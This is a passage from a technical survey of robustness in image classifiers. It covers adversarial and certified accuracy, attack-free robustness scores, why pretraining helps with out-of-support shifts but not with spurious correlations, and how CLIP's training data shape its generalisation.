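The leading ImageNet figure, from a MeanSparse model, may be too high. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists another MeanSparse model at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adaptive attack, which uses an approximation in place of the gradients that MeanSparse's added operation distorts. The lower figure puts the model second, behind one with 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive attack reduced a third MeanSparse model's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, and RobustBench ranks that model second too. A similar correction on ImageNet would lower the leading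 figure by about two points.

The snapshot also omits some strong models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

Robust accuracy alone also doesn't show how much accuracy on unmodified images a model loses when it is trained for robustness. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack and 73.12% on unmodified images. According to Bunzel, the same architectures score 8.52 points higher on unmodified images with ordinary training.

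### Certified accuracy

Some methods can prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the model's prediction. Randomised smoothing does this by building a new classifier $g$ around the network $f$. Given an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the pixels of many copies, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common class. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights instead tests weight sensitivity. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that the averaging in randomised smoothing smooths the loss around the input and reduces its curvature.

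Suppose $f$ returns the top class with probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function from the accuracy plots. To see why, move the image by a distance $r$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers that start with probability $p$, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < R$.

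Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that $g$ classifies correctly with an $R$ at least as large as the chosen radius. It is a lower bound on the robust accuracy of $g$, while an attack gives an upper bound. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because $p$ is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. It also does not apply to $f$ alone, and each prediction from $g$ requires many runs of $f$.

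The choice of norm matters here too. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by about 0.0015, or 0.4/255, produces a total change with a Euclidean length of 0.58. The certificate therefore does not rule out an attack that changes every value by 4/255.

### Models without a task head

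Many pretrained encoders produce features and no classes. Robust accuracy has no meaning for them until somebody adds a classifier, and the result then depends partly on that classifier. Researchers can instead measure how far an attack moves the features $h(x)$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2$$

PGD can search for this maximum without labels by maximizing the distance instead of the loss. It should start from a random point in the ball, because the distance is zero at $\delta = 0$ and the gradient there gives no useful direction.

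Distances between clean and perturbed features are hard to compare across encoders, since doubling every feature doubles the distance without changing the information the features contain. Cosine similarity removes this effect because it measures only the angle between the two sets of features. But an encoder that gave every input the same features would score perfectly on both measures and be useless. The distance a perturbation moves the features therefore needs to be compared with a reference, such as the typical distance between features of different classes. This movement can also give a theoretical bound on the loss of downstream robustness, but only for a given classifier on top of the encoder.

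Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, made an early measurement of this kind on language models. They compared BERT, RoBERTa (which has the same structure but more pretraining) and a network with the same structure but random weights. Since words are discrete, they perturbed the word embeddings inside each model. The attack took three steps of size 0.0005 and could change each number in the embeddings by at most 0.001. They then used distance and cosine similarity to compare the last transformer layer's hidden states, a grid of 128 by 768 numbers for each input, with and without the perturbation. The inputs came from two standard datasets, one about paraphrases and one about grammar.

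BERT's hidden states changed less than the random network's, and RoBERTa's changed less than BERT's. Yi and colleagues suggested that this might help explain why RoBERTa performs better on shifted data after fine-tuning. The evidence for that is thin, because three models are too few to separate the effect of the amount of pretraining from other differences between BERT and RoBERTa. The fixed radius is also a larger relative change for a model with smaller embeddings, and using cosine similarity on the output does not correct for that. The probe is mainly of historical interest, as a way to test a model before it has a task.

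### CLIP under natural shift and under attack

CLIP can classify images zero-shot, so its ordinary robust accuracy can be measured before adaptation. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) tested the ViT-B/16 version, a mid-sized vision transformer, using APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, at a radius of 4/255.

| Test set | Unattacked (%) | Attacked (%) |
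|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.35 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.90 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.30 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.60 | 0.01 |
| Average of the three shifted sets | 62.60 | 0.00 |

CLIP's accuracy fell by less than six points on average on the shifted test sets, but it fell to zero when an attacker slightly changed the pixels. This result holds even though only one of AutoAttack's four attacks was run, because adding the other three could not have raised the accuracy.

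Fine-tuning can also improve one kind of robustness while reducing the other. In the same experiments, adversarial fine-tuning with a method called TeCoA raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images to 31.20%, but average accuracy on the unattacked shifted sets fell to 47.20%. A fine-tuning method designed for natural shifts raised that average to 66.60% but left accuracy under attack at 0.00%, so high accuracy on sketches is not evidence that a model can resist attacks.

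Chopra and colleagues found a similar difference between natural shifts and attacks in the features of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, after ordinary fine-tuning. They averaged the features of each class and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The similarity was 0.84 between ImageNet and the naturally shifted images, and 0.48 between ImageNet and the attacked images.

Two pretrained models can both score 0.00% at 4/255 even if one needs a perturbation several times larger than the other before it fails. Repeating the attack at smaller radii would show the difference.

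### Measures that run no attack

Attacks are slow, usually need labelled data from the task, and give results only for the chosen norm and radius. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), a measure that avoids all three problems. Its hypothesis is that a robust model is sensitive mainly to the visible structure of an image, such as the outline of a face, while a fragile one is sensitive to scattered pixels.

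SGA computes one gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, using the model's own prediction as the label. It converts the image and the gradient into black-and-white edge maps $A$ and $B$ and measures their similarity. One of its options is the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

which is 1 when the edges coincide and 0 when they never overlap. The average over ten images is the model's score. The images can be unlabelled public photographs that have nothing to do with the task.

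The team tested 38 systems in four groups and checked how often SGA ranked a pair of models in the same order as 50-step PGD did. Random guessing would match PGD's order for 50% of pairs. The table gives results for ten photographs of faces or ten of places.

| Group | Models | Faces (%) | Places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, Euclidean limit | 13 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Classifiers, per-pixel limit | 14 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
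| Vision-language classifiers | 7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| Models that answer questions about images | 5 | 76.2 | 69.9 |

The average was 83.72%, but it fell to 62.08% when the team shuffled the positions of the gradient values. This drop supports the idea that much of the signal comes from spatial structure. SGA also takes very little compute. Scoring all 14 classifiers in the second group took 18 seconds on one processor, while AutoAttack needed about 5.4 hours for one model on 1,000 images. SGA was about 150 times faster per model and image.

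*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a comparable result for RDI, another quick screening score. On ten CIFAR-10 models, RDI's rank correlation with AutoAttack (Kendall's tau) was 0.82, which means the two methods put about 91% of model pairs in the same order. RDI took roughly a thirtieth of the time.

SGA is good enough to decide which of many candidates to attack first, but not to replace the attack. Its score has no unit and allows comparisons only within a group, so a user cannot use it to estimate how many inputs an attacker could break. The score also depends on how the edge maps are made. The best of 4,608 settings agreed with the PGD ranking on 97.82% of pairs, but the team could identify that setting only by looking at the PGD ranking. Agreement was weaker among some transformers, whose gradients tend to break up into patches.

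One hardened CLIP model accounts for most of the errors among the vision-language classifiers. It ranks first of seven under PGD but usually fifth under SGA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different aspects of robustness. A simpler possibility is that 50-step PGD was too weak against this model. AutoAttack could test that, and until somebody runs it, the disagreement is weak evidence either way.

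Every model in a group had a different PGD score, so at most one model in each group can have scored zero. The agreement figures therefore come almost entirely from models with some resistance to attack. They don't show whether SGA can rank ordinary pretrained models like the original CLIP, which all score about zero at the usual radius. SGA also needs an output and a loss to compute a gradient, which is a problem for an encoder that has not been fitted to any task.

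## Which failures a better starting model can prevent

A classifier can fail under a distribution shift because the new inputs, such as slides from an unfamiliar scanner, are unlike anything in its training data. It can also fail on familiar inputs because it relies on a pattern in the reference data that no longer holds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps with new kinds of input but does not correct for misleading patterns in the reference data. They start from the logistic regression theorem, in which the reference data determine one part of the final weights and the rest comes from the initial weights.

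### Why part of the initial weights survives

The model gives each input $x$ a score $w \cdot x$ and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Training minimises the logistic loss over the reference dataset $S_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)\in S_{\text{ref}}} \log\big(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\big)$$

The theorem assumes that the reference inputs lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$ with fewer dimensions than the input space. This means that some feature, or some weighted combination of features, is zero for every reference input. The assumption always holds when there are fewer training examples than features, the case that Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use to make a similar argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*

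The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum. This assumption fails if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, because doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so training never settles on final weights.

Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so training never changes the part of $w$ perpendicular to $W_{\text{ref}}$. That part also doesn't affect training, because it adds nothing to the score of any training input. Two models that differ only in this part therefore receive identical updates.

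Within $W_{\text{ref}}$, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has a single minimum $w^*_{\text{ref}}$. Gradient descent reaches this minimum from any starting point if the steps are small enough. The proof uses a step size of $4/\|X\|^2$, where $\|X\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix of training inputs can stretch a vector. Adding back the perpendicular part of the initial weights gives the theorem's result.

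### An example with two weights

Suppose each input has two features and every reference input is $(1, 0)$. Nine in ten of them have the label $+1$ and the rest have $-1$. The score is then just $w_1$, and the average loss is

$$0.9\log(1+e^{-w_1}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{w_1})$$

Its derivative is zero when $1/(1+e^{-w_1}) = 0.9$, which gives $w_1 = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$. Training reaches this value from any initial value. The other weight, $w_2$, multiplies a zero in every training example, so it keeps its initial value.

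Take one starting model with $w_2 = 2$ and another with $w_2 = -0.3$. After training, both predict $+1$ for the input $(1,0)$ with a probability of 90%, and no test on reference data can tell them apart. On the new input $(1,-2)$, their scores are

$$2.197 + 2\times(-2) \approx -1.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.197 + (-0.3)\times(-2) \approx 2.8$$

The model that started at 2 now gives the label $+1$ a probability of 14%, while the model that started at $-0.3$ gives it 94%. The initial weight alone determines the prediction, but we can't tell from the theorem which prediction is right.

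Now suppose the inputs stay at $(1,0)$ but only three in ten have the label $+1$ in the new setting. Both models still predict $+1$ every time, so their accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, and no choice of initial weights would have prevented the drop.

### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every input in the shifted data could reasonably have come from the reference distribution. For example, a set of pet photographs might show 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A classifier trained on these photographs will probably use the setting as a clue. If the proportions reverse, it will make many mistakes, even though the reference data contained some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The setting is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the reference data but isn't part of what makes an animal a cat or a dog.

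A shift is out-of-support if it introduces inputs that could not reasonably have come from the reference distribution. Night photographs are an example if all the reference photographs were taken during the day. The theorem leads to the hypothesis that pretraining improves robustness only to out-of-support shifts, by supplying features that already work on such inputs.

Shifts in the frequency of classes or subgroups are usually in-support, but they are out-of-support if a subgroup was missing from the reference data. Most natural shifts mix the two types, so the team began with artificial ones.

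### Four altered versions of ImageNet

| Shift | Reference images | Shifted images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes common, 500 rare | Frequencies reversed | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

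For each shift, the team trained a vision transformer from scratch and fit the baseline trend to its checkpoints from epochs 50 to 85. They then fully fine-tuned two pretrained transformers of the same size, CLIP and AugReg. The pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on both in-support shifts but were well above the trend on both out-of-support shifts.

The two tint shifts are the most informative pair to compare because their test images have the same kind of random tint and only the training images differ. Pretraining helped when tints were new to the model, but not when tint had predicted the label in the fine-tuning data.

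The pretrained models did show some effective robustness in only one case, when 90% of the reference images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and that pretraining helped the models generalise from the few examples they had. They give the same explanation for earlier findings that pretrained language models can resist some spurious correlations.

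Very light fine-tuning, with a low learning rate or few epochs, also left CLIP with substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint. CLIP could already classify the images zero-shot, and it had not yet learned to use the tint as a clue. But the lightly fine-tuned models were generally less accurate on both the reference and the shifted images, so their effective robustness was of little practical use.

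### Natural shifts

The experiments on natural shifts used public models: 78 trained from scratch on ImageNet as the baseline, and 55 pretrained on other data before fine-tuning on ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion image-text pairs. Some of the 55 were far above the baseline trend on ImageNet-Sketch, but on ImageNet-V2 the best had an effective robustness of only 1.80 percentage points.

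This fits the hypothesis, since sketches are new to a model trained on photographs, while ImageNet-V2 contains more photographs of the same sort. The hypothesis does not explain what causes the drop on ImageNet-V2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that its examples may be harder, but people score about the same on it as on ImageNet.

A finer test divides each shifted dataset according to how closely its images resemble ImageNet. The team fine-tuned a large CLIP model to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones and calibrated its probabilities. Bayes' rule then gives the ratio of the two densities at an image $x$:

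$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\text{ref}\mid x)}{p(\text{shift}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{shift}}}{n_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shift}}$ and $n_{\text{ref}}$ are the numbers of images of each kind. An image counts as in-support if the ratio is at least 0.2. For Sketch, there were 50,889 shifted images and 100,000 from ImageNet, so a sketch passes if the classifier gives it at least a 28% chance of being an ImageNet image.

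On Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained models had much more effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. Out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. The team therefore reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images, measured by how many baseline models got each image wrong. The difference in effective robustness shrank but remained large.

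The in-support groups are small, with 588 images for ImageNet-R and only 162 for Sketch. A single model's accuracy on 162 images typically has a standard error of more than three percentage points. For ImageNet-V2, the classifier put 8,080 of the 10,000 photographs in the out-of-support group, although the two groups look much the same to a person. It probably picked up slight traces of how the photographs were collected, so an "out-of-support" image may not show anything new. Pretrained models had very little effective robustness on either ImageNet-V2 group.

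These experiments define support using only the fine-tuning data. Web-scale pretraining data contain many sketches, so a model may succeed on sketches because it trained on similar pictures rather than because it extrapolated.

### Pretraining together with bias removal

If pretraining and bias removal fix different failures, combining them should fix more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the FMoW-WILDS satellite images, where a good score requires accuracy in later years and in every region. They used a CLIP ResNet-50 as the pretrained model and Deep Feature Reweighting to remove bias. This method trains a model as usual, then retrains only the final layer on data weighted so that each region counts equally.

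Each method gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. An image counted as corrected if the baseline often misclassified it and the improved model usually got it right. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and the combined model corrected most of both sets. However, the reweighting used validation images from outside the reference distribution, so part of its benefit may have come from exposure to the shift.

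The evidence for combining them was weaker on altered CIFAR-10 images, where each test image had a misleading tint and an unfamiliar black border. The combination had the highest accuracy under shift but not the highest effective robustness, and the two sets of corrected images overlapped more.

Another way to remove bias is to build a better fine-tuning set. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is a standard test because 24% of the women in it are blond but only 2% of the men are. A classifier can therefore reach high overall accuracy on hair colour while misclassifying many blond men. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, which for CelebA is the lowest accuracy among blond women, other women, blond men and other men.

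The team built a set of 64 images from 32 portraits of women by adding an edited copy of each. An image-editing model changed the hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse, and a mask kept the edit within the hair, so age, hairstyle and everything else appeared equally often with both labels. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and high effective robustness. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy.

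The small set of 64 images contained no men, so the model's performance on men depended heavily on the starting model. CLIP generalized from women to men better than the networks trained from scratch. The method needed more than those 64 labelled images, though, because the team chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such sets. A simpler set of 64 unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

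### From a linear model to a deep network

Fine-tuning a deep network breaks several conditions of the theorem. It changes the features, sometimes for the worse (feature distortion). Large networks often fit every training example, and then the loss has no minimum. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps can leave the span of the inputs.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so it gradually reduces the initial values that would otherwise be preserved under the theorem. Its effect in these experiments was probably small. With the ImageNet settings and a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, one of six the team tried, a weight unaffected by the data would shrink by about 3% over the full fine-tuning run.

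Salman and colleagues tested the same mechanism in deep networks by checking whether a harmful bias from pretraining remained after adaptation. They pasted a small yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result, and adapted it to other datasets without any squares. The adapted model often misclassified test images when the square was added. The effect was strongest with linear probing, but it also appeared with full fine-tuning on every dataset they tried.

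They also added squares evenly across all classes in the adaptation data, so that the square no longer predicted the class. Full fine-tuning then removed the bias, as the linear picture would suggest, since the data now covered the square. A linear probe could not fully remove it, presumably because the frozen encoder still mixed the square with features the probe needed.

Ordinary ImageNet models have biases of this kind even when nobody plants them. For example, a yellow circle makes them more likely to predict "tennis ball". After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, the models were still sensitive to yellow circles, while models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not. If yellow circles were common in the shifted data, pretraining would make a model less robust to an out-of-support shift.

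Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. Their fine-tuned models also inherited biases from pretraining, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with negligible loss of performance. This agrees with the yellow-square result for full fine-tuning. However, developers have to know about a bias to correct it this way, and someone adapting a model to CIFAR-10 has little reason to check for a bias involving tennis balls.

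Fine-tuning on data that share the bias does not correct it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a transformer for chest X-rays in which one component responds to text annotations in the corner of the image. Of the 123 images that triggered this response before full fine-tuning, 121 still did so afterwards. The overall share of images that triggered it rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, too small a change to show that fine-tuning made the problem much worse. Hospitals differ in how they annotate images and in how common diseases are, so the text helps predict the label and training does not push the model to ignore it.

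The general reason, according to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that gradient updates do not distinguish what causes a label from what merely correlates with it. Pretraining may still weaken a bias slightly, so the rule that it does nothing about dataset bias is only approximate. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measures how much classifiers rely on where things appear in an image, and finds slightly less of this reliance in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch.

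### Spurious features in CLIP

Zero-shot use involves no fine-tuning data, so any spurious features come from pretraining. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set called CounterAnimal to look for them. The researchers collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site for nature observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, the easy group contains photographs with the background on which one CLIP model was most accurate, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it was least accurate. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

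Other CLIP models had lower accuracy on the hard photographs too. The table compares some of them with models trained on ImageNet labels.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 85.03 | 70.61 | 14.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
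| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

Comparing models with nearly equal accuracy on the easy photographs is fairer than comparing raw drops. In such pairs, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 was 4.4 points ahead of its CLIP counterpart on the hard photographs, and ConvNeXt-L was 1.6 points ahead of the larger CLIP model. CLIP's advantage on sketches and paintings does not extend to these backgrounds. But the comparison favoured the ImageNet models, because Wang and colleagues picked backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. The ImageNet models also lost accuracy on the hard photographs, including 15.4 points for a ResNet-50.

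Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear version of CLIP, that training aligns captions with the background when the two go together often enough and the background signal is strong. To test this, they fine-tuned CLIP on images of objects with coloured backgrounds, where each class appeared on its own colour 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own training loss made the model no more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the background colour.

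It is less certain whether backgrounds explain the CounterAnimal drops. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so its pose differs along with the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined CLIP's errors by blocking groups of similar image regions and measuring how much the model's score for its chosen answer fell. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Errors driven mainly by the background made up 6.23% of the mistakes on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones, which accounts for little more than one point of the 14.5-point gap. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

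This method probably misses part of the effect. If CLIP mistakes a polar bear on grass for a brown bear, the important regions may all be on the bear, even though CLIP would have classified it correctly on snow. A test that changes only the background avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues built one by using an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Faults introduced by the editor could account for some of the drop.

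*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) takes the opposite approach and isolates the animal before classifying it. The CounterAnimal gaps for two strong CLIP models stayed at around 10% and 6%, so something other than the background must cause most of each gap.

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops on CounterAnimal, and the size of the pretraining set made little difference. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models zero-shot and found nearly the reverse. Its two tests were hair colour in CelebA and UrbanCars, which has two misleading clues at once, such as the city street and the traffic light when a pickup truck is pasted into that scene. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

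| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of pretraining set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Among models that differed only in the size of the transformer, the larger ones scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars, although the UrbanCars results varied widely. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on that group, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%.

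The disagreement about model size may come from differences between the tests, since CounterAnimal uses real photographs with one spurious feature and UrbanCars uses composite images with two. *From What to How* (2025) also finds that larger CLIP models do better when tested against distracting images that share a spurious feature with the right class. Filtered pretraining data helped on both CounterAnimal and UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, models trained on one filtered set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. The models also differed in type, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

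## Pretraining data, augmentation and architecture

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its training images, captions, loss function and often architecture, so comparing the two does not show which difference is responsible for CLIP's high accuracy on sketches and paintings. Researchers have tried to find out by training models that differ in one respect at a time. The best-known of these experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and most of the models are small by current standards because the method requires training many of them from scratch.

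### Images or captions

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, they needed photographs with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training photographs back to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. For 94% of the photographs, this text contains the name of the ImageNet class. They then trained the same ResNet-50 encoder in two ways, CLIP-style on the captions and as an ordinary classifier on the labels.

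On most natural shifts, the models trained with captions and those trained with labels fell on roughly the same trend line, far below the original CLIP. Training with captions gave lower ImageNet accuracy than training with labels, 31.5% against 48.7%. Starting from the original CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, raised the accuracy but added no effective robustness.

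The team also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-style web images and discarding most of the language. They pretrained a vision transformer on the images of YFCC-15M with SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

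Test-time prompts did not explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Random guessing is equally accurate with and without a shift, so mixing it in shrinks the accuracy drop but lowers accuracy on both distributions. Training set size was already an unlikely cause, since more data of the same kind mostly moves a model along the trend line.

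The remaining explanation is the choice of images, though captions helped indirectly by letting developers collect varied images without paying anyone to label them. The comparison of captions with labels is more reliable because both kinds of model were trained on the same photographs. The advantage of YFCC images over ImageNet images is less certain because Fang and colleagues measured it with ImageNet as the only reference, which Shi and colleagues later showed favours models trained on other data.

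### Quantity and diversity

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that the quantity of pretraining data matters and its diversity hardly does. The researchers pretrained standard networks on altered datasets, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 camera-trap photographs of animals, and measured effective robustness on photographs from other cameras. Pretraining on only 25,000 images gave a clear gain over training from scratch, while 5,000 images gave roughly none.

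| Change to the pretraining data | Robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| The classes merged into 5 | Lower, but well above training from scratch |
| Only objects instead of only animals, about 600,000 images each | About the same |
| More classes with fewer images in each | About the same |
| A third as many subclasses in each class, same total | About the same |
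| Plants and animals from iNaturalist instead of ImageNet | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Much lower, but above training from scratch |
| 150,000 pictures from an image generator instead of photographs | About the same |

The result for objects is surprising because the final task contains only animals. Some of the object photographs also contain an animal, but in a check of 20,000 ImageNet images, only 1.1% had both object and animal labels. The generated pictures did as well as photographs at 150,000 images but slightly worse at a million.

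The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues' point about size concerns models trained on a single dataset, while Ramanujan and colleagues varied the data used to pretrain a model for a separate task. The studies also mean different things by "diversity". Nearly all the datasets in the table consist of photographs or imitations of them, whereas web data add drawings and paintings, and there is little reason to expect paintings to help a model with images from a new camera trap.

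The benefit of more pretraining data also levels off. After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on between 15 million and 400 million image-text pairs fell on the same trend line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Camera traps may also be an unusually favourable case. On the satellite images in WILDS, pretrained models and models trained from scratch fall on the same trend line, so pretraining adds no effective robustness there.

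### When the training data already contain the test style

Web-scale data contain many drawings, so CLIP may do well on ImageNet-Sketch without generalising. Two studies tested this by retraining CLIP without such images.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began with near copies of the test images. They started from a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million pairs, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar ImageNet training image $z$ and removed every LAION image $x$ that was more similar still:

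$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between embeddings from a separate CLIP model. After this pruning, the training set was no closer to any test image than ImageNet is.

Pruning near copies of ImageNet-Sketch images from CLIP's training data removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% before pruning. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy (68.3%) would score about 14% on the sketches, so near copies explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

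This rule still leaves many drawings in the training set. A sketch of a cat stays if it is no closer to any test sketch than some ImageNet photograph is. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of an earlier pruned set consisted of drawings, paintings and other stylised images, so they tried to remove all such images.

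They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, stylised or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the picture kept fine texture. Using classifiers trained on these labels, they extracted 57 million natural images and 16 million stylised ones with about 98% precision. They also cleaned the test sets, since several sets of drawings contained photographs and vice versa. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million pairs.

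| Training images | Natural test images (%) | Stylised test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by stylised | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without stylised images, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on stylised test images but none on natural ones. On most stylised test sets, the model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on a random sample. This ratio held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million image-text pairs, so adding more natural images would probably not have closed the gap.

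The filter removed collages, images of text and other ambiguous cases as well as drawings, but putting the drawings back was enough to restore the accuracy. The remaining 17.8% may overstate how well CLIP generalises from photographs, because a filter with 98% precision could leave about a million unsuitable images among 57 million.

Most of CLIP's advantage on drawings comes from training on drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the apparent generalisation of web-scale models an illusion, which is fair for stylised images but too strong as a general claim. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. An equivalent test for ObjectNet would have to remove photographs with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from the training set, and these are much harder to identify than drawings.

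The explanation matters for inputs that are rare in the pretraining data, such as tissue images from an unfamiliar scanner, because CLIP's results on sketches are then a poor guide to performance.

### How much other styles help

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on paintings and clip art helps a model with sketches it has never seen. They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and added other styles in a controlled way, keeping the total amount of data about the same. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

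| Training images in addition to photographs | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
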